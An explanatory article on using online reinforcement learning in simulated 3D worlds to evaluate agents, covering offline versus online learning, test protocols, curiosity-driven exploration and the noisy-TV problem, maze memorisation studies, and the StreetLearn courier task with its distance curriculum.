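# Online reinforcement learning in simulated 3D environments as a way of evaluating agents

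## Learning from interaction and learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that bring it reward. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while it acts, so its own behaviour produces its training data. Researchers use this kind of learning to evaluate agents as well as to build them, by placing an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world, letting it act for a set number of steps, and scoring what it has learned to do. Most other tests in machine learning use fixed datasets. An image classifier, for example, learns from one set of labelled photographs and is tested on another, and its outputs don't affect which photograph comes next. In a simulated world, an agent that turns left sees what is on the left and may never see what was on the right.

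A small example is *FourRooms*, a task in *MiniWorld*, the Farama Foundation's minimal simulator of 3D interiors. The agent has to find a red box placed somewhere in four rooms. At each step it receives a colour image, 60 pixels high and 80 wide, of what is in front of it, and picks one of three actions: turn left, turn right or move forward. Touching the box earns a reward of 1 − 0.2 × (steps taken ÷ maximum steps), and everything else earns zero. An agent that reaches the box halfway through the allotted time gets 0.9 and one that reaches it at the last moment gets 0.8, so the reward depends far more on whether the agent finds the box than on how quickly.

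An environment step is one observation and one action, and is the usual unit for counting experience. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The reward in *FourRooms* is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only when it completes the task. An agent that starts by moving at random can therefore go through many episodes without any indication of what it should do.

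The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy, usually a neural network. In the notation of Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and the aim of learning is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

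Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the horizon, the length of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The sum inside the brackets is the return of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The probability of any particular episode $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, is

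$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $d_0$ gives the chances of the different starting states and $T$ describes how the world responds to an action. The world fixes $d_0$ and $T$, and learning changes only $\pi$. But $\pi$ sits inside the product, so a change in the policy also changes which states turn up.

### Where the training data come from

In online learning, the current policy collects experience, the algorithm uses it to improve the policy, and the improved policy collects more. Many algorithms also keep older experience in a replay buffer and train on a mixture of old and new. The agent keeps adding recent experience to the buffer, so the distribution of the training data still changes as the policy changes.

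In offline learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of experience recorded from some other policy (a person, an older program, or a mixture of several) and cannot interact with the environment until training is over. Imitation learning is the form of offline learning that copies the actions in recorded demonstrations, and it needs no rewards.

Suppose an offline learner is given recordings of a thousand skilled walks to the red box. It doesn't have to search for the box, because every recording ends there. An online learner has to find the box through exploration, which means acting to discover what the environment contains and what it rewards. Designers often make this easier with exploration bonuses (extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places) or a curriculum that starts with easy tasks. But skilled walkers rarely end up facing into a corner, so the recordings contain few such views,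 and an offline learner that turns slightly too far may see an image unlike anything in its data. Levine and colleagues write that offline learning has to answer "what if" questions, because a policy can only do better than the recorded behaviour by acting differently from it, and the data cannot show what would happen then. If the recordings never reach a rewarding part of the world, the offline learner may have no way to discover that it exists.

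A classic result about imitation, which Levine and colleagues restate, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a policy has probability $\epsilon$ of choosing a wrong action in the kinds of state that the recordings contain. It may make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps in an episode, and may then stay in unfamiliar states and keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The best possible general bound on the number of mistakes then grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner instead visits states with its own policy and an expert labels the right action in each of them, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H^2\epsilon$ is 10 mistakes and $H\epsilon$ is 0.1.

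This gap, which people often cite as the reason imitation is fragile, depends on the assumptions made. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that offline imitation can also achieve linear growth in $H$. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a single policy that the learner uses at every time step, a class of policies that contains the expert's, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. They also showed that, without further assumptions, having an expert label the learner's own states does not improve the guarantee.

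Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's motors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some smooth and stable control problems, imitation with simple policies suffers errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, relative to the error on the expert's own states. This is consistent with the linear guarantee because, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains, that guarantee requires the learner to match the expert under a measure of distance that is too strict for continuous actions. A learner that can press exactly the same button as the expert will hardly ever output exactly the same torque. Still, Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found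 no loss of performance as the horizon grew. The exponential growth is therefore a worst case that may not occur in a particular task, and one has to run the policy to find out.

### The tandem experiment

Bounds don't show how ordinary neural networks perform on ordinary tasks. The cleanest evidence on that comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney gave two learners the same data but let only one act. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment. Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one steered, and only the one that steered acquired adequate vision.

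The 2021 experiment used pairs of Double-DQN agents on 57 Atari games. Double-DQN is a standard algorithm that trains a network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the expected return after taking it, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In each pair, an active agent played the game and learned from its play. A passive agent with the same architecture but different random starting weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order, and played only in evaluation. Training ran for 200 iterations of one million environment steps each, and both agents were evaluated for 500,000 steps after every iteration.

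The passive agents generally failed to learn from the same data that their twins learned from. After 100 million steps, the two networks assigned the highest value to different actions in, on average across the games, more than 75% of the states in the data. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of the passive agent's failure. Value-learning algorithms use the network's own estimate for the next state as part of the training target, so errors can compound. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's network. The overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only a little, so they concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure without causing it. Extra training on the same data made the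 passive agent worse, which rules out simple undertraining. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's performance when the active agent took more random actions while collecting data, which made the data more varied.

In a harsher variant, the experimenters trained an agent, froze it, and made an exact copy. The frozen agent kept playing to produce data, and the copy continued training on that data. Although the copy began with a good policy and learned from data produced by that same policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy only learned, by supervised regression, to predict the returns that the frozen agent had actually obtained. Its prediction error on the data fell while its play collapsed, so an evaluation on recorded data would have shown steady improvement.

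Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of two causes: the data contain few examples of actions that the active agent rates poorly, and a flexible network extrapolates wrongly to those actions. An online agent that overrates an action soon takes it, gets a lower reward than expected and reduces its estimate. The passive agent can't correct its errors this way because its dataset is fixed. It carries them into the evaluation, where small differences in behaviour lead to states on which it has had little or no training. Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

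The experiment used 2D Atari games rather than 3D environments. The passive agents also ran an ordinary online algorithm, without the safeguards of methods designed for offline learning, which typically keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or make the value estimates pessimistic. Dataset size matters too, since earlier work had obtained strong offline results on Atari from all 200 million recorded steps of a training run, whereas the passive agents drew on a buffer of the latest million. The experiment therefore does not prove that offline learning must fail, but it shows that whether a dataset is enough to learn a task depends on more than the dataset, because the same data sufficed for the agent that produced them but not for its passive twin.

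Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, applied the design to 31 tasks that include simulated walking robots and robot arms. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The offline agents mostly did worse than the active ones, even though a world model might be expected to help them, since the way a world works doesn't depend on who is acting in it. In a simple maze, the places along the active agent's final path had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's path. According to Chen and colleagues, the policy drifts towards places where the model wrongly predicts reward. The active agent goes there and collects the data that correct the model, but the offline agent never does.

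Two of their other findings bear on how people collect datasets. Training only on the later, more skilled half of the active agent's experience made the offline agents worse, because skilled behaviour covers less of the world. Adding 10% self-generated data brought the offline agents back to about the active agents' level, and a rule that collected new data only when the model's errors looked unusually large needed 5.67% on average. The 5.67% somewhat understates the interaction used, because it counts only the data added to training, not the check itself, which ran four evaluation episodes in the environment every 5,000 steps.

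### What a score describes

A score from a simulated world can measure either a finished policy or a learning algorithm. To measure a policy, the evaluator fixes the network, runs it for many episodes and averages the returns, which gives an estimate of $J(\pi)$. Someone buying a robot would want this estimate. A learning algorithm is measured by how good a policy it produces within a set number of environment steps. The evaluator has to repeat the whole training several times from different random seeds, because a single run may do well by chance.

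Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, argue that reinforcement learning benchmarks such as Atari games stand in for other problems on which researchers hope the same algorithm will work. That hope can fail even between similar tasks. They compared algorithms on two common versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. SAC, a widely used algorithm, solved one version and struggled on the other. Two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC on the first version but earned no reward on the second. The versions differ in the robot's joints, in the reward, and in whether a fall ends the episode. A ranking of algorithms from one simulated world is thus weak evidence about their ranking in another, even when the two worlds look alike to a human.

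Sample efficiency is the name for how much an algorithm achieves per step of experience. If two algorithms end with equally good policies, and one needed a million steps and the other ten million, their finished policies deserve the same score and the algorithms do not. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns this into a formula. At each step $t$ the algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ puts forward its current best policy $\pi_t$, and its score is the accumulated shortfall from the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

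$$\mathbb{D}(\mathbb{A}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(J_D(\pi^*) - J_D(\pi_t)\right)$$

$J_D$ is the expected return on the task the designers want the policy to perform, and lower scores are better. The agent does not train on the episodes used to measure $J_D$. A step budget counts only experience in the environment, so an agent that has already trained on thousands of hours of recorded play can look very sample-efficient unless the evaluator counts the recordings too.

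### Test protocols

What we can conclude from an agent's score depends on how the test differs from the training. The simplest protocol tests the agent on the levels it trained on, where a level is one particular layout of the world. A high score then means that the agent can do well on those levels, and it may have memorised a route. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how misleading this can be. They used Procgen, a set of 16 two-dimensional games whose levels an algorithm generates from random seeds (procedural generation). They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where success on one level led to the next, and in most of the games the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers then put levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about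 the game in general.

Testing agents on held-out levels, which are not used in training, shows whether they have learned a skill or memorised the training levels. For this purpose, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on the full range that the generator can produce. Agents overfitted heavily to small training sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before their test scores matched their training scores. To measure sample efficiency, Cobbe and colleagues instead train and test on the full range, where the supply of levels is practically endless and memorising them does not help. Good results on held-out levels are evidence that an agent can handle new worlds from the same generator, but not that it can handle worlds from a different one.

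In held-out tasks, the goal itself is new. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, separates the environment (its states, the possible actions, and how it responds to them) from the task (the reward, the starting states and the time limit). The same maze can be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. The Animal-AI environment tests agents on held-out tasks by keeping the physics the same but giving them problems, adapted from research on animal cognition, that they have not met in training. Success shows that something carried over from the old tasks to the new ones. How impressive that is depends on how different the tasks are, which the field has no agreed way of measuring.

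In some competitions, entrants submit their learning code and the organisers train the agent from scratch on their own machines, with a fixed budget of steps. This makes it possible to draw conclusions about the algorithm, because entrants cannot add extra experience by submitting a network they have already trained. They can still tune the algorithm's settings to the competition's world beforehand, unless the organisers change that world for the final run.

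All of these protocols assume that learning stops before the test begins. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, argues instead that if an agent still receives a signal of how well it is doing after its release, it should keep learning from that signal, whereas a fixed policy degrades until someone retrains it. Continual learning has no final policy to score, so the evaluator has to measure reward over the agent's whole working life.

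There is evidence that this makes a difference, but it is mixed. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on Agar.io, a two-dimensional game without episodes in which cells grow by eating pellets and smaller cells. As a cell grows, it becomes slower and its field of view widens, so the agent's own success changes the problem it faces. Policies frozen after 32 million and 48 million steps did well at first but later collapsed, although a frozen policy did not collapse when there were four opponents instead of eight. Continued learning was not a safe alternative, because the performance of the standard algorithm that had produced these policies began to decline before 100 million frames even as it kept learning. It is also hard to choose an algorithm's settings for this test, because researchers normally choose the ones that work best over the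 length of the run, and an agent that is meant to run indefinitely has no fixed run length.

### Why the worlds are simulated and three-dimensional

Much of the evidence so far comes from 2D games, which are fast and easy to control. A 3D world adds difficulties that an agent in a building or on a street would also face. The first-person camera in *FourRooms* shows one direction at a time, and walls block the view. Two corners may produce nearly the same image, so the right action can depend on where the agent has already been. Agents in such worlds need some form of memory, because the current image sometimes doesn't contain enough information to choose well. Long distances also lengthen the horizon. A wrong turn at the first door may cause the agent to miss a reward hundreds of steps later, and the learning algorithm has to identify which step caused the loss.

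Simulation makes it practical for an agent to act badly for a long time, as online learning requires. Levine and colleagues describe this as expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine. A physical robot acting ten times a second would need about 231 days of nonstop operation to complete the 200 million steps of one tandem run, while Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. A simulator also returns to its starting state on command, whereas a real robot that practises closing a door needs someone to open it again after every success. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* uses this example to argue that robots should learn to undo their own work.

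The drawback of learning online in a simulator is that the agent learns the simulator, including whatever its builders got wrong or left out. Luo and colleagues describe policies that overfit to the peculiarities of their training environment and fail after minor changes to it. Online learning is especially prone to this because the agent discovers the simulator's mistakes through the same trial and error that corrects its own, and learns to exploit any that increase its reward.

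## First-person mazes: exploration and memorised layouts

Two research groups turned first-person shooting games from the 1990s into worlds for training and testing agents. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) adapted Doom so that a program could play it from the screen image alone. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) uses the engine of Quake III Arena. A ViZDoom agent sends the equivalent of key presses and mouse movements, and researchers can write scenarios with their own maps, rewards and sets of actions. A DeepMind Lab agent can walk, sidestep, jump, crouch, look around and fire. It receives a colour image and, optionally, the depth of each pixel and its own velocity. Both platforms can pause until the agent acts, so a slow network isn't at a disadvantage. ViZDoom draws nearly 7,000 small images a second on one processor core, about 200 times the speed at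 which people play.

DeepMind Lab's maze tasks differ in what stays the same between episodes. In the static mazes, the walls and goal are fixed and only the agent's starting point changes. In the random-goal mazes, the walls are fixed but the goal moves at the start of every episode. Another level generates a new maze each episode, and the agent has three minutes to find the goal and then return to it as often as possible.

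The need for memory is clearest in the random-goal mazes. A junction looks the same before and after the agent has found the goal, but the correct turn may differ. Before finding the goal, the agent should go somewhere it hasn't searched, and afterwards it should head back to the goal.

The first ViZDoom agents had very little memory. In one scenario, the agent walks through a maze with an acid floor and must collect medical kits to stay alive. Kempka and colleagues gave the network the last four frames on which it had acted, which cover about a second of play. After a million learning steps, the agent's average score was about 1,300 out of a possible 2,100, compared with 284 for standing still, and it often turned left and right on the spot instead of choosing a direction. Many later maze agents use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

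### Prediction error as a reward

Memory doesn't help an agent that never finds the goal. ViZDoom's *My Way Home* scenario has become a common test of whether an agent can find it. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a vest in one of them. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) made the reward progressively harder to find by changing where the agent starts. In the "dense" version, it starts at any of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In the "sparse" version, it always starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" version, 350 steps. An episode ends after 2,100 steps.

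Pathak and colleagues' exploration bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), rewards the agent for encountering things that it predicts badly. The predictions are made in a space of learned features, $\phi(s)$, that is meant to exclude things like the movement of leaves in a breeze. Using the error in predicting the next image would be simpler, but an agent looking at the leaves would then collect a bonus for as long as it kept looking, since nobody can predict where each leaf will be.

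To learn these features, the module trains a network $g$ to work out which action the agent took from the features before and after it. A second network, $f$, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

$$\hat{a}_t = g\big(\phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+1})\big), \qquad \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) = f\big(\phi(s_t), a_t\big)$$

The moving leaves carry no information about whether the agent stepped left or right, so the training of $g$ gives $\phi$ no reason to represent them. The bonus is the error of $f$, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

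$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

The agent maximises the sum of this bonus and the task reward. Both networks keep training on the agent's experience, so the error falls in places the agent has visited often and the bonus there shrinks.

In the sparse version of *My Way Home*, A3C, a standard learning algorithm at the time, never reached the vest alone but always did with ICM. A variant that predicted raw pixels also solved the sparse version but never the very sparse one, where ICM succeeded in 66% of runs. Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so this was presumably two runs out of three. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues later repeated the test with a different learning algorithm, PPO, in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), and ICM reached 100% in all three versions.

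In one control experiment, Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers. No agent found the vest, so the benefit did not come from just adding noise to the reward. In another, they covered 40% of the image with white noise. ICM still solved the sparse version, but the pixel variant did much worse than before.

### The noisy TV

The agent could not control the white noise in that experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the agent can produce the noise itself. They used another nine-room 3D maze, with the agent and the goal in the rooms furthest apart. An agent with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to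 a random channel.

Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. The ICM features don't prevent this. A changed picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so $g$ benefits from representing the picture, but $f$ can't predict what it will be. The agent can therefore collect a bonus at every step while staying in place.

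One might object that nobody puts such a television in a real test. But Savinov and colleagues found the same behaviour in DeepMind Lab without trying to provoke it. The standard set of actions includes firing, which changes the image in ways that are hard to predict, and their ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. They trained on hundreds of generated mazes and tested on hundreds of held-out ones, with these average results over 30 runs:

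| Bonus added to PPO | Reward, distant goal | Reward, goal behind doors | Area covered, no task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Reachability | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Visited-area oracle | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

The last column is the strongest evidence against ICM. With no task reward, the agent with the curiosity bonus covered less than half as much ground as the agent without it. Removing the firing action barely helped, as the agent then scored 87 with the bonus and 217 without it. In the videos, the agent with the bonus tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect this is because a small turn close to a wall changes the view a lot.

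Their own bonus, in the third row, measures novelty in steps. A network learns to predict whether one observation is within a few steps of another, and the agent gets a bonus only for observations that are far from everything stored in its memory during the episode. The picture after a change of channel is one step away from the picture before it, so it brings no bonus. The oracle in the last row, included for comparison, uses the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods don't have.

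Random network distillation (RND) approaches the problem by changing what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network $h$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network, $\hat{h}_\theta$, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the bonus for an observation $x$ is its remaining error:

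$$i(x) = \left\lVert \hat{h}_\theta(x) - h(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The output of $h$ has no meaning and only has to be a fixed function of the image, so that the predictor does well on images like those it has trained on and badly on others. The target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so the method first normalises the observations. Otherwise, the target's outputs might hardly vary.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the second, because each image has only one right answer, and it removes the third if the predictor can represent the target. They tested RND on 2D Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, their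 best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

A television showing static should therefore stop being interesting eventually, but this can take a very long time because every frame is a new image. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent could choose to watch a noisy TV at any time, and the bonus was highest when it was watching. Of the exploration methods tested there, only an extended version of RND beat an agent with no bonus, and only by 0.9 to 0.85. In a simpler four-room maze, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that explored by pursuing a goal. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND can also have the opposite problem, where the predictor becomes so good in general that the bonus disappears.

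A 1991 proposal was to reward the agent for improving its predictions, because it cannot get better at predicting random noise. Pathak and colleagues rejected this approach in 2017 because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure the improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) trains a model of the expected error to measure it, and its agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze than the agents it was compared with.

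Even without a television, the results in ViZDoom depend on more than the distance to the goal. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) compared several exploration methods from three starting distances, with ten runs each. Only its own method found the goal in every run, and RND came closest among the others. The "sparse" start was the hardest, probably because it lies in a side arm of the maze, although another start was farther from the goal.

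### A faster simulator with the same difficulty

Experiments like these take many runs, and the simulator's speed limits how many a researcher can do. *JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, May 2026) provides simplified versions of ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab mazes that run about six times as fast as ViZDoom on one processor core. It is written entirely in JAX, a programming library that lets the simulator and the learning algorithm run together on a graphics card. Part of the speedup comes from drawing images directly at the 64 × 64 pixels that the agent uses, whereas ViZDoom's images have to be shrunk first. When ViZDoom skips the shrinking step, JAXenstein is about three times as fast.

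JAXenstein's renderer uses the same method as *Wolfenstein 3D* (1992). For each column of the image, it follows a ray from the agent across a grid of square tiles until it hits a wall, and it draws nearer walls taller. This is very fast but only works if the world is a flat grid. JAXenstein has no stairs, jumps or differences in height, its objects are flat pictures, and the first release has no enemies. These limits are acceptable for studying exploration in mazes, but doing well in JAXenstein is no evidence that an agent can handle richer visual scenes.

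Tao and Konidaris trained a recurrent PPO agent with no exploration bonus, with RND and with ICM. The agent without a bonus failed to learn even the benchmark's simplest maze, which is small and has a single start and goal. All three agents did poorly in the smallest fixed-goal DeepMind Lab maze, which is striking because its layout never changes and the original came out ten years earlier. They conclude that first-person environments need better exploration and memory methods. However, their baselines are fairly basic, with one learning algorithm, five runs each and a small search over the bonus settings. A faster simulator at least makes it quicker to test whether other methods work better.

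### Memorised layouts

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) trained agents on five DeepMind Lab tasks whose wall layouts stayed fixed. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) examined what an agent learns when it learns a maze. They tested whether a slightly simplified version of the 2016 paper's recurrent agent could gather information about a maze and then use it.

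They generated 1,100 mazes and kept 100 for testing. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it got a reward of 10 and reappeared in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. Apples worth 1 point lay around the maze to encourage early exploration, and the network was also trained to predict depth and recognise places it had already visited. JAXenstein's agents had no such additional training, and its map format has no symbol for apples, which may partly explain why they did worse on a fixed maze.

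A high reward can come from searching well, so Dhiman and colleagues also measured how much faster the agent returned to a goal it had already found. If it reaches the goal $N$ times, at steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the measure is

$$\text{Latency-1:>1} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1}$$

which is the time taken to find the goal first, divided by the average time taken to get back to it. An agent that needs 600 steps to find the goal and then returns every 150 steps scores 4, and one that searches afresh every time scores about 1. A second measure divides the distance the agent walked on its return trips by the approximate length of the shortest routes.

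Dhiman and colleagues varied the starting point, the goal and the maze in five stages. With the maze and the goal both fixed, the agent took close to the shortest path, even from random starting points. When the maze was fixed but the goal moved between episodes, the agent usually returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, but by routes much longer than the shortest one. After training on 1,000 mazes, it took about as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time (a latency ratio of about 1), both on 100 unseen mazes and on ten from the training set. So it had neither memorised the thousand layouts nor learned to map a new one. Reward on unseen mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat up to 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned an average search strategy, for which 100 mazes were enough.

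Two tiny mazes, each with only two routes to the goal, made the failure easier to see. The agent trained on 1,000 mazes took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, no better than chance. In the first maze, it went in whichever direction it was facing.

The study tested one agent design, and later work shows that the failure was not general. Savinov and colleagues' agents reached the distant goal, worth 10 points a visit, about four times per episode in mazes they had never seen. Their policy network had no recurrent memory, so they were probably searching well rather than remembering, but reward alone can't distinguish the two. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) introduced Memory Maze to separate them. It builds a new maze for every episode and repeatedly sends the agent to one of several coloured objects, which are fairly easy to find but slow to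 find again without a memory of where they were. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced R2I, an agent that combines a world model with a long memory. After 400 million steps, R2I did better than humans on the three smallest of the four maze sizes.

The number of training layouts an agent needs seems to depend heavily on how much it has to remember. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that saw only a small patch of a 2D maze around them still did clearly better on their training mazes than on new ones after training on 20,000 layouts. By contrast, *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave a DeepMind Lab agent a map of each maze and trained it on just 100 mazes, moving to larger ones as it improved. The agent found more than 90% of the targets even in mazes larger than any it had trained on. Working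 out a layout from first-person views and remembering it is much harder than walking through unfamiliar corridors, which that agent evidently did well.

### What recorded trajectories leave out

A test on recorded trajectories would miss the exploration failure almost completely, because the recordings already lead to the reward. For example, the DeepMind Lab recordings used to train Gato, the general-purpose network in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), came from an agent that had already trained online.

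One could partly detect the noisy-TV problem by computing a curiosity bonus on recorded images. A high bonus for static would be a warning, but only if the recordings contain static. A competent player has little reason to stand still and change channels, or to fire at nothing until the ammunition runs out. Savinov and colleagues discovered the firing problem because their agent was free to fire thousands of times.

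Recordings detect memorisation better than they detect other failures, provided they come from mazes outside the training set. Memory Maze includes a recorded dataset for checking whether an agent's internal state contains the positions of walls and objects. But an agent may store a layout without using it to choose a route, and the latency ratio can't be computed from a recording of another agent. If a recorded route has 100 steps and only one real junction, an agent that follows the corridors correctly but chooses at random at the junction will match 99.5% of the recorded actions on average, yet go the wrong way half the time.

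## StreetLearn: goals that get further away

StreetLearn is a simulator that DeepMind built from Google Street View photographs. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained in it to cross parts of New York, London and Paris. In the ViZDoom experiments, researchers made the vest harder to find by starting the agent further from it, but in StreetLearn the distance to the goal grows while the agent is still learning.

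### The courier task

The simulator represents a city as a graph. Each node is a 360-degree panorama, and an edge joins two panoramas if the agent can move directly between them. Neighbouring panoramas are about 10 m apart, and each region in the study contains between 7,000 and 65,500 panoramas. The agent receives a 60-degree view of the current panorama, 84 pixels high and wide, but never sees the graph. It picks one of five actions: turn left or right by 22.5 or 67.5 degrees, or move forward. Moving forward does nothing if no neighbouring panorama is in view.

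The agent works as a courier. It starts each 1,000-step episode at a random place with a random goal. When it comes within 100 m of the goal, about one city block, it earns a reward and gets a new goal. The agent receives each goal as a list of numbers that encode the goal's distance from fixed landmarks. These numbers specify where the goal is in the city, but not its direction from the agent. The agent isn't told its own position, so it has to recognise where it is from the view. The reward is proportional to the length of the shortest path to the goal from the place where the agent received it. The agent therefore earns more for reaching distant goals, but taking a detour doesn't increase the reward.

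Real photographs include trees, traffic and varied weather, which most simulated mazes lack, but nothing in them moves, and the designers can't generate new streets. Memorising the layout is acceptable in this task, because a courier is supposed to know the city.

### Why distance matters

A small calculation shows how quickly distance defeats an agent that starts by acting at random. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a wall behind position 0. It steps forward or back with equal probability, except at position 0, where it can only step forward. Let $t_j$ be the average number of steps it needs to get from position $j-1$ to position $j$. Clearly $t_1 = 1$. Further along, it succeeds at once half the time. The other half of the time it falls back one position, and has to regain that position before it can try again:

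$$t_j = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(t_{j-1} + t_j\right), \quad\text{so}\quad t_j = t_{j-1} + 2 = 2j - 1$$

Adding these up gives the average number of steps from position $k$ to position $n$, a quantity that Lovász (1993), in *Random Walks on Graphs*, calls the access time:

$$\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} (2j-1) = n^2 - k^2$$

A goal at position 100 therefore takes 10,000 steps on average to reach from the wall, but only 199 from position 99. Half of the attempts from position 99 succeed on the first step, but the average is much higher because in some of the others the agent wanders a long way back. An agent that starts at the wall and has 1,000 steps per episode would reach position 100 in roughly one episode in 300.

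Suppose the agent has already learned to walk straight to the goal from position 90. Wandering randomly, it needs an average of 8,100 steps to reach that position from the wall, but only 179 from position 89. A curriculum takes advantage of this by always setting tasks just beyond what the agent can do.

StreetLearn's streets are fairly similar to corridors, since a panorama has only about 2.1 neighbours on average. If an agent starts at the walled end of a straight street and the goal is 500 m away, the agent is 40 panoramas from the edge of the goal's 100 m circle, and a random walk would take 1,600 moves on average to get there. For a goal 5 km away, the distance is 490 panoramas and the random walk would take 240,100 moves. Distance also weakens the reward after the agent has found it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Mirowski and colleagues used, a reward 40 steps away counts for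 67% of its full value and one 490 steps away for 0.7%.

### The curriculum and the early rewards

Mirowski and colleagues trained the agent in two phases. In the first, every new goal lay within 500 m of the agent. In the second, the maximum distance grew steadily until goals could be anywhere in the region, up to 3.5 km away in the smaller New York areas and 5 km away in London and Paris. Some goals in the second phase were still close by, so the agent faced a mixture of easy and hard journeys, with hard ones becoming more common.

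The phases changed at set times, regardless of the agent's success. Hundreds of copies of the agent were collecting experience in parallel, and it was easier to give each copy a time limit than to share a count of the total steps. On DeepMind's hardware, a day of training was about 500 million steps. On hardware half as fast, the same schedule would give the agent the longest journeys after half as many steps.

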